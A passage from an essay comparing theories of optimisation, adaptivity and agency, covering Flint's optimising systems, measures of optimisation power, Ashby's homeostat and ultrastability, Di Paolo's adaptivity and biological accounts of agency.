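The program starts at 1, where the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After many more steps it settles at 1.41421. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 5 halfway through, the slope there is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, followed by 4.20 and 3.94, and the program still ends up at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody overwrote a value like this while they were running.

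The basin has an edge, like the ball's bowl, so it is smaller than Flint's description of it as every number the computer can store. With this step size, every start above 0 and below about 15.9 leads to √2. A start at exactly 0 stays there because the slope is zero, and a start at −1 leads to −√2. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 25, the program overshoots to −37, then to 170, then to about −19,500, and never comes back.

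The definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to return. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the optimiser, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. In his view, a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. These replies answer both counterexamples, but they don't give Filan what he wanted, a way to tell whether a particular program is an optimiser.

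A review under Flint's essay objects that the idea isn't new. The clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin just gives it another starting point there. Without that clause, the definition describes what mathematicians call an attractor, as Flint more or less acknowledges.

This may be an advantage, since mathematicians know a lot about attractors. A standard way to prove that a system will reach its target, under mild conditions, is to find a quantity that falls at every step until the system gets there. This quantity is called a Lyapunov function. In the program above, $(x^2-2)^2$ is itself a Lyapunov function for starting values between 0 and 15.9. So we can sometimes prove from the code alone that a program optimises, which is part of what Filan wanted.

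### How agents become a special case

Flint grades optimising systems along three dimensions:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley recovers from changes to its position or speed, but a fence across the slope stops it. If we add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the fence.
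- Duality is how far we can separate the part that optimises from the part that it optimises. A robot moving a vase is easy to divide in this way. A tree is not. Its DNA is in every cell and does nothing without the rest of the tree, which can grow back even after someone cuts it off at the base.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change would leave an equally good optimising system with a different target. A few altered memory cells could make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley instead. To redirect the ball on its own we would have to reshape the valley, and to change the shape of a tree's leaves we would have to edit the genes in all of its cells at once.

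An agent is then an optimising system that scores high on all three. The part we can separate out contains the policy, and the part where a small change gives the system a new target contains something like the utility function. The standard picture assumes a boundary between agent and world, but on this account a system may have such a boundary to a greater or lesser degree. Being an agent of this kind can also make a system easier to disable. The robot makes the ball's journey more robust, but cutting one wire can disable the robot, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling.

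The review under Flint's essay argues that this leaves out learning. On its view, agency is optimisation plus learning, because an agent can steer any of a class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A defender can reply that the basin may include different worlds as well as different positions in one world. If a robot can get the ball to the bottom of any of a thousand unfamiliar valleys, its basin spans all of them.

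That reply describes what learning achieves, but not how a learner achieves it. Flint hopes his approach will avoid the pitfalls that Demski and Garrabrant found in embedded agency, and it doesn't require us to draw a boundary around the agent first. But we can describe the program that takes $5 when it could have had $10, together with its small universe, as a system that moves towards a state where the program has $5. This description doesn't tell us how the program should have assessed the option it didn't take, so a theory of optimisation would need something extra to deal with choice.

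### A test on a grid

Flint's examples are informal, and the ways one could disturb a tree are hard to count. Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, defined robustness and retargetability in an exact setting. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Krakovna and Kumar take a pattern of cells, place it in various surroundings, and ask in which of them the board ends up with a chosen property. They have to separate the pattern from its surroundings only at the start, because after that they just apply the rules to the whole board.

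The block, a square of four live cells, is the Game of Life's counterpart to the bottle cap. Left alone, it never changes. If we remove one cell, the other three each have two live neighbours and survive, and the empty corner has three and comes alive, so the block is whole again after one step. Krakovna and Kumar did not think this was enough to make the block an optimising system, but they would count it as one if it also recovered when other patterns hit it. Another small pattern, the eater, can do this. When a glider (a pattern that travels across the board) hits it in the right way, the eater destroys the glider and returns to its original shape.

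At first they also counted the empty board as an optimising system, since a few stray live cells soon die and leave it empty again. They revised the post after realising that, by this standard, every finite pattern is an optimising system, because stray cells elsewhere on the board die out in the same way.

A reader defended the original verdict with the example of two distant planets on course to collide. The universe as a whole is heading robustly for that collision, whatever people on Earth do in the meantime. The reader suggested accepting this and then dividing the universe into parts that don't affect each other. Either way, a disturbance should count only if it reaches the part of the system that produces the result, a condition Flint's definition lacks.

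### How small is small?

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, without saying how small. If it leaves out a single state, is that enough? A natural answer is to grade systems by the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{size of basin}}{\text{size of target set}}$$

A system that goes from any of 1,024 states to one of four scores 8 bits, the same as the farmer. This measure also gives rising entropy a very low score. A sealed box of gas drifts towards disordered states as if they were a target, but nearly all its possible states are disordered. If 99 per cent of them were, the score would be about 0.015 bits, and the true share is far closer to 100 per cent. Flint accordingly says that the universe as a whole is not an optimising system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

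But the ratio depends on how we measure sets of states. Suppose a machine receives square tiles with sides of up to 10 centimetres and trims them all to sides of 1 centimetre or less. If we measure the range of sizes by side length, the target is a tenth of the basin, and the machine gets 3.3 bits. If we measure it by area, the target is a hundredth of the basin, and the machine gets 6.6 bits. Yudkowsky's formula has the same problem. *How to measure optimisation power* considers the claim that a one-in-a-million solution would take a million random tries to match, and asks what exactly "a million random tries" means.

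The choice of variables can even change whether a system counts as optimising. Flint says that balls bouncing around a billiard table are not an optimising system, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. That is right if a state is just a list of positions. But if a state also includes velocities, as it did for the ball in the bowl, then the states in which every ball is at rest are a tiny fraction of all possible states, and the balls reach one of them from almost any start, even if they are nudged on the way.

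Physics has a natural way to measure sets of states, but using it makes the problem worse. For a closed system of particles that obey Newton's laws, we can use volume in the space of all positions and momenta. Liouville's theorem shows that a set of states keeps the same volume as the system evolves, so a large basin can't shrink into a small target. A ball settles at the bottom of a bowl only because friction turns its motion into heat, and the atoms of the bowl can carry that heat in an enormous number of ways. If we include every atom in the state, the target set is at least as large as the basin.

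Yudkowsky recognised this problem and answered it with an example. Suppose one switch decides whether the world is saved, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it into the right position must release some disorder elsewhere, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat. We care about the switch and not about the photon. If we cared equally about everything, he argues, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimisation impossible. Every measure of optimisation therefore depends on which variables we track, as well as on how we rank their values.

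### Rankings and gambles

A ranking shows which of two outcomes is better but not by how much, and this matters when outcomes are uncertain. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, each equally likely if nobody does anything. One action guarantees the outcome worth 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores −log₂(2/3), or about 0.58 bits, on Yudkowsky's measure. Another action gives an even chance of the worst outcome, which scores 0 bits, and the best, which scores 1.58, for an average of 0.79. The measure rates this gamble higher, although its expected utility is 2, compared with 3 for the first action.

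An obvious repair is to put utilities into the formula. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an earlier post in the same series inspired by Claude Shannon's measure of information in bits, tries weighting each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst one. But the score then depends heavily on what the worst outcome is, and we can make it as small as we like by adding to the list a catastrophe that could never happen. The post also considers a method of Wentworth's for translating utility into bits, under which one bit is one unit of utility. Doubling all the utilities would then double the amount of optimisation, even though it makes no difference to what an agent chooses.

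*Optimisation Measures* then lists conditions that a good measure should meet. It should vary smoothly, and it should not depend on the zero or the unit of the utility scale. It should be zero when expected utility stays the same and rise when expected utility rises. And the score for an action should be the average of the scores for its possible outcomes. The post proves that any measure that meets all these conditions is just expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit. A typical example is:

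$$\frac{EU(\text{action}) - EU(\text{default})}{u(x_1) - u(x_2)}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two fixed outcomes. For the farmer with the ripe wheat, let harvesting today be the default, and let the fixed outcomes be the full crop and the storm-damaged one. Waiting then scores (73 − 60)/(100 − 10), or about 0.14. This is correct, but it tells us nothing that her utility function didn't.

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about averages. His measure scores an action by the smallest shift in probabilities away from the default that would have achieved at least as much. An action that shifts the probabilities a lot for a small gain therefore scores low. The proposal meets the remaining conditions, but the published formula gives an infinite score to any action that makes the best outcome certain when it was only possible by default, which is hard to accept.

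A year later, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offered a more developed measure, with algorithms for calculating how goal-directed a system is, either for a known utility function or for a whole class of them. But the paper defines the measure for causal models and for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical setting in which a decision-maker picks actions. Someone has to specify which parts of the model are decisions before calculating the measure, so this is closer to a theory of agents than to the broader theory Flint had in mind.

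In a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair argued that a measure of optimisation doesn't need utilities, because optimisation is just the movement of a state up a ranking. Agents do need utilities, because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose the states are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best, and an agent has to choose between two actions. One gives a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D, and the other gives a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. To choose, the agent needs to know how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B, which the ranking doesn't show. Natural selection involves no such choice, since mutations arise and some of their carriers die.

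This is a good reply because it uses a defect of the measure to explain where agents begin. It also limits what a theory of optimisation can do alone. The farmer was gambling when she decided whether to wait, and a theory with only rankings can describe how good her harvest was but not how she should have decided.

### Selection and control

In 2019, Demski drew a related distinction between selection and control. A selection process can try out many candidates and keep the best, like an engineer who tests fifty wing shapes in a wind tunnel. A control process gets only one run and can't undo its actions, like a pilot landing in a crosswind. Yudkowsky's formula is a natural fit for selection, and Flint's definition for control, since it describes a single system that follows a single path and has to cope with whatever happens on the way.

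The two can be combined. A chess program gets only one game, but before each move it can examine thousands of possible continuations in its internal model. The forum post *Optimisation* similarly distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour selected for its results. Bacteria, for example, become resistant to antibiotics through selection, without predicting anything. The post adds that every optimiser that predicts came from selection and often still bears traces of it.

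If optimisation covers two different things, the laws of one may not hold for the other. Selection by random trial, for example, follows a simple law. Anyone who tries 1,000 random candidates and keeps the best can expect to score about 11 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, and each doubling of the number of candidates adds another bit. This law doesn't apply to the pilot, because she has only one landing.

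Some cases of optimisation are hard to classify. To find the lowest point of $(x-3)^2$, a program can take the derivative, $2(x-3)$, set it to zero and solve for $x = 3$. It never improves on a rough estimate, and if somebody overwrites a number halfway through, the answer will probably be wrong. Most people would still say that the program solves an optimisation problem. It hits a very small target on Yudkowsky's measure, but it is a poor optimising system on Flint's definition because it recovers from hardly any disturbance.

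### Balls, colonies and people

Dovetail's web page *Defining optimization* states that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. The group is willing to call every attractor an optimiser, including the ball in its bowl, but regards such cases as boring and says that agents are the more interesting class. Someone who wants a theory of optimisation needs to pick out the interesting cases without just calling them agents, and Flint's dimensions are the best attempt so far. Applied to the seven test cases, they give roughly these results:

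| Case | Reaches a small target from many starts? | Can we separate the optimiser? | Would a small change give a new target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Yes, if only pushes disturb it | No | No |
| Bottle cap | No, the water just stays put | No | No |
| Thermostat, heater and room | Yes, in ordinary weather | Yes | Yes, a turn of the dial |
| Natural selection | Roughly, while the environment is stable | No | Sometimes, through the environment |
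| Ant colony | Yes, with food in the nest as the target | Partly | Probably not |
| Chess table | Yes, it never loses a position it could save | Yes | No |
| Person | Yes, for many separate tasks | Largely | Yes, often with one sentence |

Retargetability can distinguish the chess table from a planner, even though both play perfectly. The table, together with a board and an opponent, is a strong optimising system, because the opponent's moves are disturbances and the table copes with all of them. But it is very hard to retarget. A program that searches for good moves has its objective in one place, and changing a sign there could make it play to lose. To make the table play to lose, somebody would have to rewrite an astronomical number of entries.

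The thermostat is more of a problem because it is easier to separate from its surroundings than an ant colony, and much easier to retarget, but few people would call it the better example of an agent. The colony is more robust. It can find new food, repair its nest and replace its dead, whereas a thermostat may be unable to keep a room warm if a window is open in January. For the grades to match our judgements, robustness would have to count for a lot more than the other two dimensions, and nobody has worked out how much more.

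A person doing a single task fits the definition well. Someone building a house keeps going despite rain, late deliveries and a missing wall. It is harder to name a small set of states that a person's whole life is heading towards. People take up new goals and drop old ones, and some of their goals have no end point. Flint notes that someone who wants money has no final balance at which to stop, only a scale on which more is better. To describe such a person, the theory needs to allow targets that change.

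## The case for a theory of adaptivity

Whatever goals people pursue, they have to keep their temperature, blood sugar and oxygen within narrow limits, even when the weather, the food supply or their own bodies change. A theory of adaptivity starts from this requirement. It offers an explanation of where a system's most basic targets come from, since a system that misses them ceases to exist. It also covers what a system does when its usual way of reaching those targets stops working.

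### Staying within limits

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a brain could be a machine and still change its behaviour for the better. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) called a form of behaviour adaptive if it keeps an organism's essential variables, the quantities closely tied to its survival, within physiological limits. He rejected defining adaptive behaviour as responding "correctly", because that could only mean "as the experimenter thinks it should". One essential variable is the concentration of glucose in the blood, which should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls too low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. If it rises too high, the pancreas releases more insulin, and the liver takes glucose out of the blood.

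The definition also applies to learning. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may stalk it, sniff it or walk into it. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and backs away as it flares up, so its skin stays at a comfortable temperature.

We could call the experienced cat and the fire an optimising system in Flint's sense, because the cat's skin returns to a small range of temperatures after a disturbance. But this description leaves out how the kitten became an experienced cat. Ashby pointed out that "adaptation" can mean either shivering when it gets cold or acquiring the ability to shiver, and that learning is a change of the second kind.

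Ashby explained adaptation by a mechanism he called ultrastability, which Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, describes as double feedback. A fast loop runs from the organism to its surroundings and back, through its muscles and senses. A slower loop runs through the essential variables and does nothing while they stay within limits. When one of them goes out of bounds, the slower loop changes the organism's internal settings, and so how it reacts in the fast loop. If the new reactions bring the variable back within limits, the settings stay as they are, and otherwise they change again.

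Ashby compared two automatic pilots, both connected to an aeroplane's controls the wrong way round. An ordinary one keeps increasing a slight roll until the plane crashes. An ultrastable one also makes the roll worse at first, but the growing roll forces its settings to change until it reaches a setting that levels the plane.

### The homeostat

To test the idea, Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's position controlled the electric current that its unit sent to the other three, and the currents from those three pushed the magnet. Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, which determined how strongly and in which direction the incoming currents pushed. Ashby took the values for these positions from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations.

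While a magnet stayed near the centre, its switch did not move. If the magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and the switch stepped to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

In the simplest experiment, Ashby connected one unit to itself and pushed the magnet, which returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection, so that the current drove the magnet outwards. When the magnet reached the limit, the switch moved to a new setting, which happened to bring it back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

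In another experiment, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of until the machine was finished. The machine became unstable, stepped through its settings and settled again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable once more, because the new settings only worked with the fibre in place.

The homeostat had no plan for dealing with glass fibres, and its switches received only the information that the present arrangement was failing. This is the best evidence for treating adaptivity as more basic than agency, because it shows that a very simple machine can cope with a situation its designer did not foresee, without being given beliefs or a utility function. However, Conant and Ashby later argued that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

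Ashby acknowledged the machine's weaknesses and pointed out that animals share several of them. An ultrastable system needs a warning before the damage is done. Animals spit out strychnine because it is bitter, but have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. He also described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and so lacked the signal that should have changed her behaviour. She had broken her arm as a baby without crying, and her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

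The homeostat was much worse than animals at remembering. If it adapted to one situation and then to another, it usually had to start again from scratch when the first came back. A child, by contrast, does not forget two times two after learning two times three.

### Why adaptation goes part by part

The size of the system was a more serious problem. Ashby imagined a system of $N = 1{,}000$ variables, each with a chance $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ of becoming stable in any given second. The time they all take to become stable depends on how they are connected.

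- If all of them must succeed in the same second, the average wait is $1/p^N = 2^{1000}$ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries.
- If they settle one after another, and each keeps its success while the next one tries, the wait is $N/p = 2{,}000$ seconds, or about 33 minutes.
- If all of them try at the same time, and each keeps its success, even the slowest will usually finish in about 11 seconds.

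Ashby gave eight minutes for the second case and half a second for the third. Both figures are too low, but the errors hardly matter next to 10²⁹¹ centuries.

A large system can adapt by trial and error only if a part that has found a good setting can keep it while other parts are still searching. The homeostat doesn't allow this, because every unit affects every other, so a change in one can stop the others' good settings from working. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot controlled by a homeostat and reported that adding units increased the time it took to adapt.

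In some animals, different parts of the body learn separately. If an experimenter feeds a sea anemone pieces of meat alternating with pieces of paper soaked in meat juice, always on one side of its mouth, it takes in both for eight or ten trials and then starts to reject the paper. If the experimenter moves the food to the other side of the mouth, the anemone accepts the paper again, and that side has to learn to reject it too.

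Complete separation is also a problem, because separate parts can't coordinate. A learner driver who tries to change gear may disturb the steering and find the car heading for the pavement. A skilled driver can do either without disturbing the other, but can still combine the two to take a corner. Ashby concluded that a brain needs parts whose independence is partial and temporary. In 1956 he noted in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that he had now "proved necessary" the separation of learning parts, with a better proof than the one in his book.

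Ashby's result is the kind of general truth that Carnap wanted a good concept to yield. It applies to magnets, anemones and drivers, and we can state it without mentioning beliefs or preferences. But it assumes that each trial shows only whether the present setting works. The program that searched for the square root of two also had the slope, which showed which way to move. A similar program can improve a thousand numbers at every step, without waiting for any of them to be exactly right. Ashby's calculation therefore covers blind trial and error, but may not apply to other ways of adapting.

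The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry* makes a related objection, that Ashby's account doesn't fit the growth of an embryo, which more or less gets its shape right the first time. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, on the same site, criticises his claim that every isolated system governed by fixed laws moves towards equilibrium, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all the states open to them. It nevertheless finds some truth in Ashby's work and proposes reworking his results in terms of attractors, which would bring the mathematics of adaptivity close to Flint's.

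### Better and worse ways of staying alive

Ashby's definition also leaves unclear how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the organism, and in what sense the variable was essential if the organism survives. Di Paolo put these questions to his students in 2006, and traced the problem to Ashby's decision to treat adaptation and viability as the same thing.

Di Paolo had proposed a remedy in a paper the year before, building on the work of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They described a living thing as a network of processes that continually produces its own parts and boundary. A cell either does this or it doesn't, so a slowly starving cell qualifies just as fully as one with plenty of food, and the description gives no basis for calling its condition worse. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity as a separate requirement. While it is still viable, the system must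 respond differently depending on whether it is heading towards the edge of viability or away from it, and its response must tend to turn it back from the edge.

A swimmer in cold water starts to shiver long before her temperature reaches a level that would kill her. Her body responds to the direction in which her temperature is heading, so nothing essential has to fail first. Ashby saw part of this when he wrote that an ultrastable system should meet its critical states before its essential variables reach their extremes. Di Paolo made this sensitivity to direction part of the definition of adaptivity, and used it to explain how some states can be worse than others for the system itself, whatever an observer prefers.

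Di Paolo had also tested Ashby's mechanism in robots that moved towards light. Each artificial neuron changed its connections whenever its activity became too high or too low. He used simulated evolution to produce robots that found the light and whose connections seldom needed to change. He then swapped a robot's left and right sensors, which had never happened during evolution. The robot became unstable, its connections began to change, and it eventually learned to approach the light again. The essential variable was the neurons' activity, and reaching the light mattered only because evolution had linked it to keeping that activity within bounds. Without that link, the neurons' activity might have stabilised while the robot sat in the dark.

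In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used this work to define agency by three conditions. First, an agent must be an individual, which means that its own activity marks it off from its surroundings. Second, it must regulate its exchanges with the world rather than only being pushed around by it, which makes the interaction asymmetrical. Third, it must have norms, which means that it can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own need to continue. A leaf blowing across a lawn fails the second condition. A thermostat fails the first because a factory made it, and the third because somebody else chose the temperature.

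The viability measure that Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert published in 2018 is more mathematical. A living thing stays within a small range of states, and when it dies it drifts into the much larger range open to dead matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore measured viability by low entropy, that is, by how little uncertainty there is about the system's later state. To find out what a system's knowledge of its surroundings is worth, they scramble the correlations between the two, leave everything else about each as it was, and see how much viability the system loses:

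$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}, \qquad V = -H(X_\tau)$$

Here $H(X_\tau)$ is the entropy of the system's state after a time $\tau$.

Suppose that a creature's food is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and that it has a sensor that is always correct. It always eats, so it stays in its single living state, and the entropy is zero. If we scramble the correlation between the sensor and the food, the creature goes the wrong way half the time, starves, and ends up in one of eight equally likely dead states. The entropy is now 2.5 bits, made up of one bit for whether it lived and an average of 1.5 bits for which dead state it is in (three bits in half the cases). One bit of information about the food therefore increased the creature's viability by 2.5 bits. If the creature's colour also happens to match that of a nearby stone, scrambling that correlation doesn't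 change its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the term "semantic information" only for correlations that affect viability.

By this measure, a thermostat's reading has almost no meaning for the thermostat, which will last about as long with a wrong reading as with a right one. This clearly answers a case that was a problem for the theory of optimisation. But low entropy is an imperfect proxy for being alive. An animal that moves among many states while alive and stays in a single state once dead would count as more viable dead. The measure also scores a fixed reflex the same as a learned response, so it shows how much a system's survival depends on information, but not whether the system can change its behaviour.

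### Learning that never finishes

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan criticise three habits in this branch of computer science. Researchers concentrate on modelling environments and say little about agents, they assume that maximising a reward can express every goal, and they treat learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution. Abel and his co-authors would rather treat learning as continual adaptation.

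Abel and other colleagues had already made this more exact in 2023. They defined a continual learning problem as one in which the best agents never settle on a fixed way of behaving, as they eventually would in an ordinary learning problem. A shopkeeper whose customers' tastes never changed could find the right prices and stop thinking about them. If tastes keep shifting, any shopkeeper who stops adjusting prices will eventually do worse than one who continues.

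A 2025 follow-up, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measures an agent's plasticity, which is how far its observations influence its later actions. Its empowerment is how far its actions influence its later observations. The two are the same mathematical quantity with the direction of influence reversed, and the main result is that a tension between them limits how much an agent can have of both. A clerk who copies out whatever arrives in the post has a lot of plasticity, but he has no empowerment if the same letters would arrive whatever he wrote.

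This work gives a theory of adaptivity some of the theorems it needs, but it only weakly supports replacing agents as the subject of the theory. The first of the three complaints is that the field pays agents too little attention, and both measures assume an agent with observations and actions. Kenton and colleagues, who defined an agent by whether its policy would adapt, also used adaptivity to improve a theory of agents. The 2025 measure of plasticity doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones, so an agent that responds disastrously to every observation could still score highly.

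### Beetles, rocks and bacteria

Philosophers of biology have gone further in treating agency as a special case. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that agents are a subset of goal-directed systems. A goal-directed system shows persistence, meaning it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity, which here means it finds that course from many starting points. A dung beetle, for example, rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, over stones and through grass, before other beetles can steal it.

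Babcock and McShea think that goal-directed behaviour needs guidance from something larger than the thing being guided, which they call a field. A dung beetle, for example, steers by polarised light in the sky. When experimenters blocked beetles' view of the sky with small head shields, the beetles could no longer find their way from the dung pile. Gravity is also a field, and it guides a rock falling down a well, so Babcock and McShea count the rock as goal-directed, though only minimally.

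Agency begins when the guiding field and the thing it guides are both inside the system. Babcock and McShea compare a person carried out to sea by a rip current with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Both move steadily away from the shore, but only the second moves because of her own wants, which Babcock and McShea describe as large patterns of brain activity that direct smaller centres of movement. A system has more agency the more layers of such control it contains. A bacterium has a little, and so does a hurricane, because its rotation shapes its own eye. The rails on the Aldabra atoll, a lineage of birds that has repeatedly lost the ability to fly, evolve in a consistent direction but have no agency, because the island's ecology directs them from outside.

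An odd consequence of this definition is that a bacterium has more agency when there is no trail of food to follow. It swims at random under its own control, and eventually starves. Babcock and McShea accept this, and say that organisms do best when they give up some control to their surroundings. Their view, which they reached from biology, resembles the tension between plasticity and empowerment. If they are right, a theory that covered only agency would miss much of why organisms succeed. Many people, however, will take the starving bacterium as a sign that the definition is too far from the ordinary concept of agency. Since persistence and plasticity are close to Flint's definition of optimisation, the broader concept that this argument supports looks more like optimisation than adaptivity.

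In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda compares two other accounts of what makes an organism an agent. The constitutive account defines agency by an organism's internal organisation. For example, a cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, the enzymes help to make the membrane, and the network maintains itself by drawing on its surroundings. On this account, the cell's goal is to maintain that organisation. The dynamical account, which Fulda has helped to develop, defines agency by a pattern of behaviour. Here, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach under many conditions by choosing among its available responses according to what its surroundings offer.

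Fulda has two main objections to the constitutive account. First, animals have goals they can fail to reach without dying, as when a lizard misses an insect. Second, the fact that an action causes an organism to persist doesn't explain what the organism would have done in different circumstances. A cheetah turns left because the gazelle has turned left, and it would have turned right if the gazelle had. The goal of catching the gazelle explains both, whereas a description of the muscles and nerves that produced the left turn explains only that turn.

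But the dynamical account doesn't explain what makes such behaviour physically possible. Fulda thinks it can still define agency, while the constitutive account can explain what produces it. He compares agency to viscosity. Honey, water and milk have different molecules, but physicists can describe how all three flow without going into those differences, and use a separate theory for the molecules that produce the flow.

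The comparison with fluid dynamics is attractive to anyone who, like Altair, wants a theory that doesn't depend on what agents are made of. It also makes the dynamical account seem a little more developed than it is, because fluid dynamics has equations that engineers use to design pipes and aircraft. Fulda's account has three concepts (goals, a repertoire of responses, and what the surroundings afford), and he defines each partly in terms of the others. This circularity is acceptable in a basic theory, and he points out that physicists define viscosity in a similar way. But the concept of viscosity is justified by the laws it appears in, and the dynamical account has yet to produce comparable laws.

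### Planners, martyrs and firms

A system can be powerful without adapting. A chess program whose code and settings never change can beat every human player by searching ahead from each position. If adapting means changing one's way of behaving, the program doesn't adapt, and a theory of adaptivity leaves out one of the most capable planners we know how to build. If adapting only means responding suitably to new conditions, both the program and a thermostat adapt.

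Ashby acknowledged that the difference between the two meanings depends on how we describe a system. If we count the homeostat's switch positions as part of its state, one fixed rule governs everything it does, as in any ordinary stable system. The rule seems to change only when we look at the magnets alone. This is one reason to suspect that adaptivity depends on how the observer describes the system.

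A defender can answer that the chess program would fail if somebody changed the rules, whereas a person would learn the new ones. This is true, and the program does lack something valuable. But the program is still powerful within chess, and people who study agents because they are worried about powerful ones need to include it.

Survival is also a poor model of what many systems aim at. Ashby asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and replied that his definition was meant mainly for simpler creatures. But it has exceptions even among those. Ashby set aside behaviour that maintains the species, yet we wouldn't say a Pacific salmon fails to adapt when it swims up a river, spawns and dies. People give up their lives for causes, and many more give up some health for money or pleasure.

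We could extend the theory by letting things other than bodies have conditions for continuing. Di Paolo and Barandiaran have explored this for habits, which last only as long as people repeat them. Smoking can then have its own norms, which conflict with the smoker's survival. This helps with habits, but it is less convincing for a goal that somebody adopts and pursues only once, such as proving a theorem. Alternatively, we could say that a system adapts if it keeps succeeding at whatever it is trying to do. This covers Archimedes and the salmon, but we then need an independent account of what each of them is trying to do. A theory of agents uses a utility function for this, and a theory of optimisation uses a set of target states. Viability was attractive because it seemed to make both unnecessary.

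A theory can cover a wide class of things and still be useful, as the theory of gravity does, if it identifies something important that they share. This matters because another objection to a theory of adaptivity is that it covers too much, including lineages adapting to islands, immune systems to infections, and firms to their competitors. Ashby's result that systems adapt faster when their parts can adapt separately may hold for all of these. For example, a firm that can reorganise its warehouse without retraining its accountants will find a good arrangement sooner than one in which every change affects everybody.

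But the result applies to these systems because they all use trial and error. When a firm commissions a forecast and changes its prices before demand falls, it adapts by prediction, so Ashby's waiting times don't apply to it. If most of the laws turn out to hold only for particular ways of adapting, the general concept may be useful mainly for grouping those laws.

### Which of the seven cases adapt

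The ball, the bottle cap and the chess table don't adapt. The ball returns to the bottom of the bowl after a push, but if we turned the bowl over, it would roll off and not come back. The cap just stays in place. The table lists a move for every position, but if we changed the rules so that knights moved like bishops, it would still list the moves for the old game. Excluding these cases is an advantage over the theory of optimisation, under which we had to count the ball and the table as optimising systems and then explain why they were uninteresting.

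The thermostat keeps a variable within limits, but its own survival doesn't depend on them, and it always responds in the same way. It has Ashby's fast loop but not the slow one. We could add the slow loop with a device that reversed the connection to the heater whenever the room kept getting colder. The thermostat would then be a very modest adaptive system, though the limits would still serve somebody else's needs.

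It is harder to say whether a lineage adapts by natural selection, because the answer depends on what adapting means. Ashby modelled learning on natural selection, since in both cases what fails disappears and what works remains. A lineage does change when conditions do, so it adapts if adapting only requires its members' traits to keep up with the environment. But selection favours whatever reproduces best at the moment, even if this makes the whole species more likely to die out. The lineage is therefore not regulating its own viability in Di Paolo's sense, and it does not adapt if adapting requires it to pull back when it nears extinction.

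The ant colony is the clearest success for a theory of adaptivity. A colony must meet certain conditions to survive, and it changes how it forages when food runs out. Unlike the theory of optimisation, a theory of adaptivity easily ranks the colony well above the thermostat, because the colony can change its own ways of coping and its survival depends on them.

A person adapts in every sense discussed here. The theory can explain why someone who loses her job looks for another, learns new skills or moves to a different city, and why she abandons methods that don't work. It has more difficulty explaining what she does once she is safe and well fed. She may spend ten years writing a symphony that nobody asked for, and her essential variables will stay within limits whether or not she finishes it.

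## The case for replacing the concept of an agent

A composer who spends ten years on a symphony is a clear example of an agent, but her survival doesn't explain her work, and no small set of target states explains it very well either. We could keep adjusting the definitions until one fits her. Alternatively, "agent" may be a single word for several things that obey different laws, in which case no definition will fit them all and a general theory should start from other concepts.

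### Dropping a concept and dividing one

Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought wood and metal lose as they burn. Their successors explained it by oxygen, which burning things take up, and dropped phlogiston. By contrast, people kept the concept of jade after the French chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that the stones they called jade are two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jewellers still sell jade, but a mineralogist who wants to predict how a piece will behave needs to know which mineral it is.

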